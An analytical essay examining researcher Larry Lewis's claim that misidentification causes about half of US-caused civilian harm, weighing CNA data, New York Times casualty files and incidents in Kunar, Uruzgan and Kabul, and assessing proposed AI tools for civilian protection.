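# Larry Lewis on misidentification as a cause of civilian casualties, and what AI could change

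## What Lewis claims and what counts as misidentification

Larry Lewis is a researcher at CNA, a US non-profit whose scientists have collected data alongside American forces in every major conflict since the Second World War. He studies how armed forces accidentally kill civilians. His central finding is that US forces in Afghanistan often killed civilians because they mistook them for the enemy, and not only because the civilians were near the enemy. He also argues that artificial intelligence (AI) could help prevent some of these mistakes. Both claims depend on how he classifies the accidents.

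CNA came to the subject through friendly fire. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) recount in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* that American weapons caused a significant fraction of US casualties in the 1991 Gulf War, and that CNA analysts later began reconstructing such incidents and comparing many of them. When the analysts applied this method to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they found that one of the friendly fire incidents had also harmed civilians. The pilot had sound information about a threat but associated it with the wrong location, where there were civilians and friendly troops.

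In 2010 Lewis and Sarah Sewall of Harvard University wrote the Joint Civilian Casualty Study for senior US commanders. One of those commanders, General David Petraeus, called it "the first comprehensive assessment of the problem of civilian protection", according to CNA's archived biography *Larry Lewis, Ph.D*. Lewis advised the State Department on civilian protection from 2015 to 2017 and was a primary author of President Obama's 2016 executive order on civilian casualties. He also founded CNA's Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence. He is now a principal research scientist, according to CNA's programme page *Civilian Harm Mitigation* and the panel discussion by Anderson, Finkelstein and colleagues (2026), which the legal site Lawfare released in February.

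CNA states that it has led or contributed to every US assessment of civilian harm mitigation, and Lewis told AI Magazine (2021) that nobody else had really done this kind of analysis. This has given him unusual access to military records, but it also means that the versions of his figure published over the years come from one body of work and don't confirm one another.

### Two mechanisms

Lewis uses "collateral damage" to mean harm to civilians who are too close to a valid military target when it is attacked. Misidentification is when attackers mistake civilians or a civilian site for a valid military target and attack them. In these cases, there may be no enemy at the scene.

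The scheme covers only direct harm that the attackers did not intend, or that they foresaw and accepted as lawful. It excludes deliberate and indiscriminate attacks on civilians, as well as the slower harm that follows when a strike cuts off water or electricity. Any share calculated within the scheme is therefore a share of the harm it covers, not of all the suffering a war causes.

The distinction mattered in Afghanistan because, according to Lewis, commanders considered only one of the two mechanisms. US and international forces introduced measures to reduce civilian harm between 2006 and 2008, but the number of incidents kept rising. Lewis and Ilachinski attribute the failure to a false assumption that civilians died because they were near real targets. At an event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Lewis said that two commanders of the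 international force, Generals McNeill and McKiernan, cared about the problem but misunderstood it (CSIS's *Improving Civilian Protection in Conflict* is the transcript). This is his own explanation of why the measures failed, and other things also changed in Afghanistan in those years.

### The branches of the classification

Lewis and Ilachinski divide misidentification into two branches and collateral damage into three. The small cases given here for each branch are invented.

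**Misperception** is misidentification in which appearance, behaviour or other information, such as an electronic emission, a phone's signature or an informant's tip, makes civilians look like a threat. For example, a drone crew might see a farmer kneeling at dusk to clear a drain beside a road that patrols use, and conclude that he is burying a bomb. Troops typically believe they are defending themselves and read hostile intent into what someone is doing, as Lewis described earlier in *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis paper for the US Joint Staff. Intent is much harder to judge correctly when the enemy doesn't wear uniforms.

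**Misassociation** is misidentification in which correct information about a real target gets attached to the wrong person, vehicle or place. For example, a surveillance team might follow an insurgent commander's white van into a covered market, pick up a different white van at the far exit, and strike it. Nothing about the second driver looked threatening, but the team struck his van because of sound evidence about the commander. Lewis and Ilachinski describe two common ways this happens. A team can lose the target and resume tracking a civilian without noticing the swap, or one unit can hand a target to another, which looks at a different spot and finds the wrong people there.

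**Anticipated harm** is harm to civilians that planners expect and accept. In another invented case, planners expect a strike on an ammunition store to injure the family next door, but go ahead because they judge that the military gain justifies it under the law of war. In most of the incidents that Lewis and Ilachinski reviewed, the attackers had not expected to harm any civilians, although anticipated harm is probably what most people picture as collateral damage.

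**Unanticipated presence** means that the target was valid but the attackers did not know civilians were there. For example, two days of aerial surveillance might show only fighters at a house while a family shelters in the cellar. Civilians may also arrive after planners have completed the collateral damage estimate, the military's forecast of the harm an attack will do to civilians. In a hurried engagement, there may be little formal estimate. Lewis and Ilachinski use the term "transient civilians" for people who walk or drive into the target area around the moment of attack.

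**Unanticipated effects** occur when a weapon misses, hits but does more damage than the planners calculated, or sets off something else. For example, a bomb could strike a shed as intended but ignite fuel inside, burning down the neighbouring homes. In the 2013 paper, Lewis treated weapon malfunctions as a rare cause outside the two main mechanisms. By 2022, he had included them in collateral damage.

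The category depends on what the attackers believed about the people they hit. In the "double tap" strikes in Afghanistan, for example, a second strike killed people who had rushed to help the victims of the first. Some news reports alleged that US forces were targeting the rescuers. Lewis and Ilachinski say that the forces struck again because the first attack had not worked, and that they had not adequately estimated who was nearby by then. If so, the deaths count as collateral damage. They would count as misidentification if the crew had taken the rescuers for fighters, and would fall outside the scheme if the crew had aimed at them knowing who they were. An analyst therefore needs good evidence of what the crew believed, and much of that evidence comes from the military itself.

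### Why a precise weapon does not help

Militaries have spent heavily on precision, which reduces collateral damage. A guided bomb lands closer to its aim point, so it can carry a smaller warhead and do less damage to nearby buildings. But when attackers misidentify civilians as a target, the civilians are the aim point, and Lewis and Ilachinski conclude that a precision-guided munition "has no value" in sparing them. If anything, accuracy makes their deaths more certain. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) similarly notes that weapons can now strike within metres of a chosen point anywhere on earth, but that misidentification remains unsolved.

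The collateral damage estimate also leaves out civilians whom the attackers mistake for the target, because it forecasts harm only to the people around the target. A careful estimate can therefore be zero for a strike that kills a carload of civilians.

The remedies differ accordingly. At checkpoints, most of the harm came from misperceived behaviour, when drivers failed to slow down and soldiers fired. Drivers often could not see a waving soldier through the dust, and some took a green warning laser as a signal to proceed. Better communication helps here, such as clear signs, rumble strips, and telling local people beforehand what to expect. A remedy based on the wrong cause can increase the harm. Forces in Afghanistan gave up warning shots after a few had harmed civilians, and according to Lewis and Ilachinski the total harm then rose, because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to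 warn people.

Rumble strips would not prevent civilian casualties from artillery. Doctrine had gunners fire their first rounds beyond the target, on the side away from friendly troops, and then correct back towards it. This is sensible on an empty battlefield, but in a town the first rounds may land on civilians nobody has seen. Where no friendly troops are close, it is better to look for signs of civilians and place the first rounds on the side of the target away from them. To guard against misassociation, the team needs to check repeatedly that the vehicle on the screen is still the one it started with.

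One remedy, tactical patience, does apply across the mechanisms. It means taking available time to check a target and its surroundings before attacking. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew that saw two figures digging in a road and suspected a bomb. The crew did not have to attack immediately, so it moved to get a second angle, saw that the figures were children, and held fire.

Misidentification also hurts the attackers militarily, unlike ordinary collateral damage, because they waste a weapon and the real target may get away. Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* that protecting civilians and fighting effectively can go together, though they concede that some situations still force a choice. A crew that waits for a second look, for example, will sometimes be holding fire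 against a real bomber. Whether extra checking helps overall depends on how often the first look is wrong, which can only be determined with data.

### From "primary cause" to "about half"

Lewis has changed how he describes the size of the problem. His strongest wording, a ranking, is in the 2013 Joint Staff paper, which cites the 2010 study for it. In a report on autonomous weapons by CNA (2018), he gave a fraction instead, and he has used the fraction since.

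| Date | Source | Wording on misidentification | Where | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis | "the primary cause" | Afghanistan | Civilian casualties |
| March 2018 | CNA | "about half" | Afghanistan | US-caused civilian casualties |
| February 2022 | Lewis and Ilachinski | "about half the time" | Afghanistan | Incidents |
| August 2024 | Lewis and colleagues | "about half of all civilian harm" | Operations in general | Harm, then incidents |

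In interviews, Lewis has tended not to rank the causes. He told BBC World in August 2018 that there were "two main mechanisms", without saying which was more common. In December 2021 he told Schifrin and Rogin of PBS NewsHour that the same patterns had recurred over thousands of strikes, but again didn't say which was the most common. When Lewis and Ilachinski do call something "one of the leading causes" of harm in recent US operations, they are referring to harm to transient civilians, which is a form of collateral damage.

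"Primary cause" and "about half" are just about compatible. If two mechanisms account for nearly everything, a share of 53 per cent would fit both descriptions. But none of these statements includes an exact percentage, and a share of 47 per cent would also be "about half" but probably not the "primary cause".

Lewis moves between counting civilian harm incidents and counting casualties. An incident is one use of force that killed or injured civilians, however many there were, so a cause's share of incidents can differ greatly from its share of casualties. If five checkpoint shootings kill one person each and five air strikes kill nine each, the shootings make up half of the incidents but a tenth of the deaths. In Afghanistan, air strikes did tend to harm more people per incident than other kinds of force. A cause that accounts for half of the incidents therefore need not account for half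 of the victims, and without the underlying counts it is hard to know whether its share of victims is higher or lower.

The 2024 wording also no longer mentions Afghanistan. Lewis and colleagues draw on more than 2,000 cases from several countries, but they acknowledge that all of them come from low-intensity operations (counterinsurgency and counterterrorism). To see whether the findings might apply to a large conventional war, they looked at friendly fire in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and in high-intensity exercises, and found similar kinds of error. This reasonably supports the claim that the same mistakes occur in large wars, but it is little evidence of what share of civilian harm they cause. Lewis observed in 2013 that Iraqi uniforms, military equipment and distance from civilian areas had made it easier to tell soldiers from civilians in 2003 than in Afghanistan, which suggests that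 the share varies with the enemy.

When the law professor Rebecca Crootof repeated the figure in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), she put back "in Afghanistan" in square brackets, which the 2024 sentence leaves out. The published texts best support the 2018 and 2022 version, that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian harm that US forces caused in Afghanistan. That puts it roughly level with collateral damage, but does not make it the leading cause of civilian deaths in war.

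### The argument about AI

Lewis's case for AI starts from human error. He argued in 2018 that if people at the trigger mistake civilians for fighters this often, keeping a human in charge of the final decision will not protect civilians by itself, and much of the useful checking has to happen earlier. He and Ilachinski add that AI is good at well-defined problems, and that the classification identifies some. Of the four functions they would start with, two guard against misidentification (noticing a swapped vehicle or an overlooked red cross) and two against collateral damage (noticing new arrivals or a changed scene). They expect such tools to lower the risk without removing it, and they doubt that militaries want them enough to build them. They also accept that AI can endanger civilians, whether it only advises people or controls weapons that fire on their own. In 2018 Lewis proposed testing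 autonomous weapons by comparing how often they hit the wrong people with how often other weapons do. The same comparison would suit the advisory tools, and it would require someone to count mistakes with and without the software.

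## Reviews of many incidents: where the figure of one half comes from

Lewis's figure came from a method CNA had developed to analyze friendly fire. Its analysts reconstructed each incident from every record they could get, including investigation reports, digital data from weapons systems and press accounts. Lewis and Ilachinski say that comparing incidents revealed causes nobody had identified before.

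### Checkpoints and convoys in Iraq

The first large set of civilian cases came from the insurgency in Iraq. Most of the harm there resulted from "escalation of force", the military's term for moving from warnings to gunfire when a person or vehicle seems threatening. These shootings, at checkpoints and around convoys, caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005. That was eight times the highest figure for Afghanistan over a similar period, according to the 2013 paper by Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, which attributes the difference partly to traffic, roads and where the troops were.

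Commanders in Iraq had started counting these casualties in 2004, but only for this kind of incident and for certain periods. In mid-2005 they changed their procedures, and casualties dropped significantly. CNA's analysts studied the data after the drop and found that soldiers misidentified people and tended to fire at distances far greater than self-defence required. Both problems later reappeared in Afghanistan, and the 2013 paper says the lessons from Iraq did not seem to have reached Afghanistan.

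Neither account gives a percentage for misidentification in Iraq. But if most of the harm came from soldiers misreading drivers, misidentification's share in those years was probably well above half.

### Afghanistan, 2008 to 2010

The International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan, began tracking civilian harm in late 2008, at first so that it could answer outside allegations. It used a spreadsheet that listed each incident's date, time and place, the unit, the type of operation and the number of civilians harmed. ISAF put more resources into the tracking in 2009, and CNA's analysts periodically reviewed and corrected the entries.

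In May 2009 an incident at Bala Balouk, in the western province of Farah, showed how little earlier efforts had achieved. Analysts did a quick study of Farah, then a broader second phase the same year. The Joint Civilian Casualty Study, which Lewis wrote with Sewall, followed in August 2010. For the 2009 work, the analysts started with operational records and added press reports and information from civil society groups where they had it. The added sources matter because a military log contains only what the unit believed it had hit.

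The 2013 paper does not include the counts behind its phrase "the primary cause". Lewis and Ilachinski also don't give the number of Afghan incidents or the years behind their phrase "about half the time", so outsiders cannot recalculate the share. Outsiders also have little to check it against. Shortland, Sari and Nader complained in *Recounting the Dead* (2017) that, beyond annual reports, there had been a lack of data-driven analysis of how many civilians ISAF operations killed.

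CNA has analysed many more incidents than the Afghan ones. Lewis and Ilachinski put the total at "about 2,000" real incidents in one place and "several thousand" in others, without explaining the difference. They drew their classification of causes from incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen (where the Saudi-led coalition caused the harm), but did not publish the share of incidents due to each cause. A few clear cases are enough to show that a type of accident exists, so these incidents can support the categories but not any percentage. Their remark that transient civilians were one of the leading causes of harm in recent US operations suggests, if anything, that collateral damage accounted for a larger share of the harm after Afghanistan.

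### The fall in harm after 2009

Lewis also cites what happened when commanders acted on his diagnosis as evidence for it. Earlier measures that had failed included the 2005 rules for approving operations, known as the "Karzai 12" after the Afghan president, and a 2007 tactical directive that ISAF rewrote in 2008. According to the 2013 paper, reliable numbers for Afghanistan only begin in 2009, so part of the rise in incidents between 2006 and 2008 could be due to better reporting. The paper claims only that the early measures failed to reduce high-profile incidents.

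After the 2009 study, ISAF changed its directive on air strikes and its guidance for checkpoints, and the United States improved training before deployment. Civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within the first year and kept falling. The 2013 paper found no apparent harm to the mission and no increase in friendly casualties.

A before-and-after comparison like this can show that harm fell and that protecting civilians did not obviously get more soldiers killed, but it is less good at showing why harm fell. Forces might have fought less, so Lewis and Ilachinski also looked at the harm rate, the share of strikes that harmed civilians. The rate of harm per operation fell too, where they could measure it, which makes a lull in fighting an unlikely explanation. But they accept that such rates also depend on the surroundings, the enemy's tactics and the type of operation.

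ISAF commanders also restricted the use of certain air-delivered weapons at the time, as *Minimizing civilian harm in populated areas* (2017) describes. Given the high toll of air strikes, using fewer of them could have lowered the total even if troops misidentified civilians as often as before. Better tracking, however, should have raised the recorded numbers, in which case the real improvement was larger than 20 per cent.

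The fall is also little help in estimating the share of harm due to misidentification, because the reforms addressed both mechanisms. The checkpoint guidance mainly addressed misidentification. Under the 2009 directive, leaders had to limit air strikes on residential compounds, which might contain unseen civilians. Analysts then noticed that crews were taking more care over compounds but still bombing groups of people in the open. They also found that air strikes called in self-defence sometimes continued after the danger had passed, without the approval that an offensive strike would have needed. ISAF issued further guidance on both problems. Testing the figure of one half would require knowing how much casualties from each mechanism fell.

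A smaller episode has a similar weakness. In January 2011, CNA's analysts saw harm rates worsening for several types of operation and alerted ISAF. ISAF changed its procedures, and the rates went back down. The warning may well have helped, but there was no comparison group, and an unusually bad month is often followed by a better one anyway.

### Half of the incidents, or half of the victims

The 2022 figure is a share of incidents. Misidentification's share of casualties also depends on the average number of casualties in each type of incident. Suppose there are 50 misidentifications with 2 casualties each and 50 cases of collateral damage with 5 casualties each. Misidentification then causes half of the incidents but only 100 of the 350 casualties, or 29 per cent. If the averages were reversed, it would cause 71 per cent of the casualties.

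Either result is plausible in Afghanistan. Checkpoint shootings usually involve one vehicle, which pulls the average for misidentification down. But an air strike on a gathering mistaken for fighters can kill dozens, because the crew is aiming at everyone there.

### The Pentagon's files on Iraq and Syria

The best outside test comes from the later air war against the Islamic State (ISIS). Khan (2021), reporting for the New York Times, used freedom of information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of the military's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports "credible", meaning that the strike more likely than not harmed civilians. Khan visited the sites of 60 of these cases. At 35 she could locate the exact point of impact and find survivors and witnesses,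 and she checked casualties against death certificates, identity papers and hospital records.

Misidentification was involved in only 4 per cent of the cases in the files, or about nine of the 216. At the sites the Times visited, it was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of civilian deaths and injuries. Khan's figures for other causes look quite different depending on what one counts:

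| Factor | Cases in the files | Casualties in the files | Incidents at sites visited | Casualties at sites visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | 4% | not given | 17% | nearly a third |
| Failure to detect civilians | a fifth | slightly under a fifth | 37% | nearly three-quarters |
| Civilians entering after the weapon's release | more than half | 10% | not given | not given |
| Secondary explosions | not given | nearly a third | not given | half |

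Several things often went wrong in one strike, so the factors overlap and their shares of casualties at the sites add up to more than 100 per cent. Transient civilians are the most common factor by number of cases but make up only a tenth of the casualties, because such strikes typically killed one or two people. Going by the site figures, incidents involving misidentification harmed on average more than twice as many people as incidents without it, so ranking the causes by number of incidents alone would underrate misidentification here.

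In *"Mistakes" in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) studied the same files with a team of research assistants, who read the credible assessments and discussed the patterns they saw. Their analysis is qualitative and repeats the newspaper's percentages, so the two works provide only one set of numbers.

The site figures also come from a small sample. If the 17 per cent refers to the 35 strikes that Khan could locate, it represents six incidents. If those 35 were a random sample of all credible cases, the true share would probably lie between 8 and 33 per cent. But they were not random, because a flattened house is easier to find years later than the spot where shrapnel hit a passer-by. Still, the share of incidents is well below half in both the files and the site visits.

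### How a misidentification disappears

The 4 per cent is probably too low, because a crew that mistakes civilians for fighters may not know it. If a crew bombs a house and kills six farmers, believing they are fighters, it reports six enemy dead and the strike is recorded as a success. If a missile kills a pedestrian who walked into view after launch, the crew can see the mistake on its screen. Hathaway and Khan note that casualties of this second kind are the ones the military is most likely to identify by itself.

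An outsider can still report the farmers' deaths, but the review that follows will rarely establish who they were. It relies mostly on video the military recorded to see whether it had hit the enemy. Across the 1,311 assessments, investigators visited the site of only one strike and interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. A former high-level official told Khan that when the military misidentified a target, "you would almost never know".

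In January 2017, for example, a strike on a supposed headquarters for foreign fighters in Mosul destroyed three family homes and killed 16 civilians. A nearby house that ISIS fighters did use was untouched. The 82 seconds of footage that reviewers had showed no dead civilians, and they dismissed the allegation that civilians had died. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of follow-up by the Times.

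American forces reported in July 2016 that they had killed 85 ISIS fighters at Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria. The military's investigation later conceded that between 7 and 24 civilians "intermixed with the fighters" might have died. Khan documented the deaths of more than 120 villagers, and survivors told her there had been no sign of ISIS near the houses where they were sheltering. If the villagers are right, Tokhar was a case of misidentification and one of the deadliest incidents of the war, rather than collateral damage with a modest toll, as the military's account implies. Wrongly counting the dead as combatants therefore changed both the recorded number of civilian victims and the apparent cause of their deaths.

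The military sometimes sees that the dead include women and children and still does not count them as civilians. After a 2019 strike at Baghuz in Syria, US Central Command said the strike had killed 16 fighters and 4 civilians. It did not count another 60 of the dead as civilians, giving as one reason that women and children in the Islamic State sometimes took up arms.

Lewis had made the argument about undercounting before Khan published her numbers. In December 2017, according to the Department of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered a study of civilian casualties from air and artillery strikes. The study's report, dated April 2018, found that the procedure for identifying targets had enough guidance and structure and did not add to the risk. Lewis and a colleague dissented in a footnote. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon; Review of Civilian Casualties resulting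 from United States operations*, a summary in a database on reparations, sets out their reasoning. They argued that the study relied on interviews, and that personnel are generally unaware of a misidentification when it occurs. Because few US troops were on the ground and the standards for accepting outside reports were strict, they thought it "reasonable to expect a systematic undercounting". The legal site Just Security pointed out that this was the only issue on which the report recorded a disagreement. According to Khan, the report included almost none of Lewis's own analysis for the study.

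The footnote is more convincing that misidentifications were undercounted than about how many were missed. It supports the claim that misidentification is a main cause by citing the 2013 Joint Staff paper, which Lewis wrote himself about earlier operations. Undercounting would also have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. If half of all incidents were misidentifications, the military would have to recognise collateral damage 24 times as readily as misidentification for the files to show 4 per cent. The military does catch some misidentifications. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, describes a strike in Raqqa in December 2016 that killed at least seven civilians. The coalition had watched the building for six hours and wrongly concluded that the civilians were carrying weapons and wearing tactical vests. The military's own assessment revealed the error.

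### A different war and different categories

Some of the gap is probably real. The Afghan data cover every kind of operation, including checkpoints and convoys, where nervous soldiers had seconds to judge whether a driver was a threat. The files cover only air strikes, in a war with few American troops on the ground to feel threatened. Without the checkpoint shootings, the share of misidentification in the Afghan figures would presumably be lower.

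Khan and Lewis also define their categories differently. Khan discusses Tokhar under failure to detect civilians, because the planners believed there were none in the area. Lewis's definition counts a strike on houses that contain only villagers as misidentification, so Tokhar would move to that category, as would some of Khan's other cases of failure to detect civilians. If all the cases in her category moved, and none already counted as misidentification, the share of incidents involving misidentification would rise from 17 to 54 per cent at the sites and from 4 to about 24 per cent in the files.

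That figure is an upper limit, and the true one must be lower. In March 2017, for instance, the United States bombed a building in Mosul to kill two ISIS snipers on the roof. The strike set off explosives inside and killed more than 100 civilians sheltering below. The snipers were real, so Lewis's scheme would class this as collateral damage, although the planners had failed to detect anyone else in the building. By his definition, misidentification probably caused less than half of the acknowledged incidents in Iraq and Syria. Finding out how much less would require sorting the cases again one by one, using evidence from the ground about who was there.

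## Single incidents, and how AI might have changed them

Lewis also argues from individual incidents, because they show when someone could have caught the mistake. Two of the incidents he describes most fully were in the Afghan provinces of Kunar and Uruzgan. He and Ilachinski later tried out their proposals for AI on a third, in Kabul.

### Three mistakes

On 15 May 2011, American soldiers at a mountain observation post in Kunar saw four people on the next ridge who seemed to be digging and moving rocks. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day for a week, and had previously fired from near that spot. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. An hour later, the district police reported that it had killed one girl and wounded four others, all aged 6 to 17.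 Lewis recounts in CNA's 2018 report that the girls were cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

This was misperception, because everything the soldiers noticed was really there but they misread it. They probably also overlooked someone, since they had counted four people and the attack hit five.

The mistake in Uruzgan took much longer. On 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team and its Afghan partners were waiting for daylight to begin a search when they received intelligence of a coming attack. The crew of a Predator drone saw two SUVs driving towards the team and assumed they carried enemy fighters. The crew watched for about three and a half hours as the SUVs changed direction several times, stopped so the passengers could pray, and moved away until they were about 12 kilometres from the team. A pickup truck also joined them. Helicopters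 then attacked with missiles and rockets. The pilots stopped when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear, running from the vehicles.

The convoy carried more than 30 civilians. The official inquiry put the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured, according to the U.S. Forces Afghanistan summary, *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). Lewis writes of 23 "casualties", a word that normally includes the injured. The passengers included students, shopkeepers and people travelling to medical appointments, according to the essay *Under Afghan Skies (1)* on the site Geographical Imaginations.

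This was misperception too, but trained imagery analysts studying the drone's video at another base had seen evidence against it and reported children to the drone crew. The analysts had no direct line to the troops in Afghanistan, and the ground force never learned of their report. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) that the drone crew was in the United States and that a military air controller relayed its messages to the ground commander. The inquiry found that the crew had ignored or downplayed signs that the convoy was harmless.

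A press release by CNA (2018) about a talk Lewis gave at the United Nations differs from this account, dating the strike to 2003 and saying that the drone crew failed to observe the children. The difference affects the remedy, because a better detector might have saved the children if nobody had seen them. But the analysts had seen them, so the ground commander mainly needed to hear from the analysts, which requires a shared message channel but not AI.

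The third strike came on 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul. Days earlier, a suicide bombing at the airport had killed 13 American troops and more than 170 Afghan civilians. The US military mistook an aid worker for another bomber on his way to an attack, and used a drone to fire at the car he was driving. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. According to The Washington Times (2021), the Air Force's inspector general found that a child was visible on the surveillance video minutes before the strike, but that analysts could easily have missed the child.

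Lewis and Ilachinski see two causes in Kabul: misidentification of the driver, based on his appearance and behaviour, and collateral damage to transient civilians. Strictly, their definition of collateral damage requires a valid target, and there was none. But the distinction is still useful, because the crew would have killed children it didn't know about even if the driver had been a bomber.

### The human at the trigger

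In 2018 Lewis wrote for diplomats discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations. Many of them hoped to protect civilians by requiring a person to approve each attack. People approved the attacks in Kunar and Uruzgan, and Lewis cites both as evidence that involving a person in the final decision does not guarantee a good outcome.

Lewis wants more checks earlier because a soldier deciding whether to fire often has little time and depends on information others have passed on. Preparation leaves fewer judgements to make at that point. After 2009, planners in Afghanistan began to establish what normal civilian activity looked like before an operation, so that troops would be less likely to mistake it for a threat. They also placed snipers in advance, which reduced the need for artillery and bombs.

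Lewis also compared drones with manned aircraft in Afghanistan. Drones carry high-resolution cameras and weapons designed to limit collateral damage, but their rate of civilian casualty incidents was ten times higher. He blamed complicated command arrangements and poor information sharing, both of which were present in Uruzgan. He limits the finding to that time and setting. Drones and manned aircraft may have flown different missions, so the comparison doesn't prove that the command arrangements caused the gap.

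Moving checks earlier can also introduce new errors if a machine does them. In April 2003, a Patriot air defence system in Iraq misclassified an American fighter jet as a ballistic missile. The operator put the firing units into operating mode without examining the track data, and seconds later the system fired automatically and killed the pilot. Lewis warns that people may trust a computer's earlier conclusions too readily, even when they make the final decision.

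Cases like these can show that people make such mistakes and how, but not how often, because Lewis picked incidents that had ended badly. An attack that a doubtful soldier called off would not be among them. Even in Uruzgan, some people judged well. The analysts noticed the children, and the helicopter pilots broke off the attack. The cases also don't let us compare people with machines. It is easy to imagine software that would have recognised the sickle when we already know what the object was.

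### From causes to AI tools

In their 2022 study, Lewis and Ilachinski linked four leading causes of civilian harm to nine measures that might reduce it, and then linked each measure to kinds of AI that might support it. Five of the measures are broad:

- a fuller civilian pattern of life, meaning a record of normal activity in a place or by a person
- a more complete collateral damage estimate
- better development of targets
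- a choice of weapons that adapts to the surroundings
- tactical patience

The other four are narrow tasks, and the study recommends starting with them.

A larger table in the study matches 33 classes of AI application with 26 actions that militaries can take to protect civilians. The average action has 7.3 matches, though some of the totals in the study's text differ from those in its tables. Lewis and Ilachinski filled in the table themselves, marking a match where they thought an application could plausibly help. The counts are therefore evidence that AI has many conceivable uses for protecting civilians, but not that any of them works.

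The alert for transient civilians would use software that recognises people and vehicles in video, similar to that of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying AI to surveillance and targeting. It would warn the crew when someone entered the area around the target. Drone operators often miss such people because they zoom in just before firing. In Afghanistan, crews learned to switch to a wider view before deciding. Software could keep monitoring the wider area while the crew looked at the target, provided that a camera still covered that area. The warning would have to come early enough for the crew to abort the attack or steer the weapon away.

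Another alert would come from software that compares the images used for the collateral damage estimate with newer ones. The estimate describes one moment, and Lewis and Ilachinski say that militaries have no standard process for checking whether conditions have changed since. The software might detect extra cars beside a building, which could mean that families had moved in. It would not detect a family that had arrived on foot and stayed indoors.

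Software meant to catch misassociation would keep checking that the vehicle on the screen was still the one the team had first identified. Crews often fail to make this check. The hard part would be telling two similar cars apart after the target had been out of sight for a while.

Finally, software could look for protected symbols, such as a red cross or red crescent on a hospital, and alert the operator or a commander. People miss these symbols when they are concentrating on a threat, or when an infrared camera makes colours hard to distinguish. The software would only make sure that somebody had seen the symbol. It could not determine whether an attack was lawful, because a hospital can lose its protection and fighters can misuse the symbol.

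### Would they have helped?

Lewis and Ilachinski suggest three tools for the Kabul case. An alert about transient civilians might have led commanders to recheck the area. Software could also have paused the attack automatically when it detected them. Identifying a civilian pattern of life might have cast doubt on the belief that the driver was a bomber. His car had reportedly stopped at the aid organisation's premises that day. The military treats visits to suspected enemy locations as evidence against a person, but it had no equivalent process for noticing visits that suggested someone was harmless.

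The alert is the most convincing of the three, since the child was visible but easy for people to miss. It could also have saved the driver, whom the crew had misidentified, by leading them to hold fire. But commanders thought they were preventing another massacre at the airport, so they might have overridden the alert or decided there was no time to wait. The original misidentification would have made them more willing to accept the risk to the child.

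The proposals fit the other two incidents less well:

| Proposed tool | Kunar | Uruzgan | Kabul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert for transient civilians | No | No | Possibly |
| Alert for changes since the estimate | No | No | Possibly |
| Misassociation alert | No | No | No |
| Recognition of protected symbols | No | No | No |
| Civilian pattern of life | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Tactical patience | Possibly | Little | Possibly |

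Two of the four starting functions guard against misidentification, but they work only when a crew has switched targets without noticing or a site carries a symbol. None of the four directly addresses the misreading of behaviour, which was the error in both Kunar and Uruzgan. For example, if an alert had shown that a fifth person had joined the girls on the ridge, the soldiers might only have concluded that there was another fighter.

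A system that tracked the civilian pattern of life would address the problem more directly. If the soldiers in Kunar had known that girls regularly cut grass on that ridge, they might have looked for sickles. But such a system is much harder to build than a detector for red crosses. The study's table lists 19 classes of AI for it, more than for any other action. They include sensor networks, behaviour analysis and causal reasoning. The system also needs data about ordinary life, which war disrupts. If its data had been mostly records of attacks from the ridge, it might have confirmed the soldiers' suspicion.

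Tactical patience has 18 matches in the same table. Software might support it by pausing an attack when certain risk factors are present. A pause could have helped in Kunar, where the girls were not shooting at anyone. In Uruzgan, the inquiry credited the ground commander with tactical patience for letting the situation develop for several hours, but the extra time did little good because he still lacked the analysts' report of children.

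### An alarm is safer than a list of targets

The same detector can be fairly safe or very dangerous depending on what people do with its output. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 people in a district are combatants, and that a system for nominating targets correctly classifies 95 per cent of combatants and 95 per cent of civilians. On average, it will flag 9.5 combatants and 49.5 civilians, so about five in six people on its list will be civilians.

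Suppose an equally accurate detector warns of unseen civilians, and 10 out of 1,000 planned attacks would hit civilians the crew has not noticed. The detector gives about 10 correct warnings and 50 false ones. These numbers are the same as in the first case, but a false positive here delays an attack instead of putting a civilian on a list of people to attack.

Both examples are invented, and the result depends heavily on how rare combatants are. If half of the 1,000 people were combatants, the list would contain 475 of them and only 25 civilians. A human reviewer could also remove civilians from the list, but would need better evidence than the system had used.

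Alarms can also do harm. The delay an alarm causes can let a real attacker escape or kill someone, and a crew that hears five false alarms for every true one may start to ignore them. Crews may also treat silence as permission to fire. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, call this an omission error, in which the system fails to give a warning and the person relying on it fails to act. An alarm is sure to do no harm only if crews keep looking as carefully as they did without it.

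### What trials have shown so far

In their 2022 study, Lewis and Ilachinski took an incident whose outcome they knew and asked which of their own proposals might have helped. They did not run any software on the Kabul video. They also accept that no tool can eliminate the risk. Maps go out of date, a warehouse may become a place of worship, and the weather can wear away a painted cross. In a footnote, they say Australian field experiments had shown that recognising protected symbols is useful, but they give no error rates.

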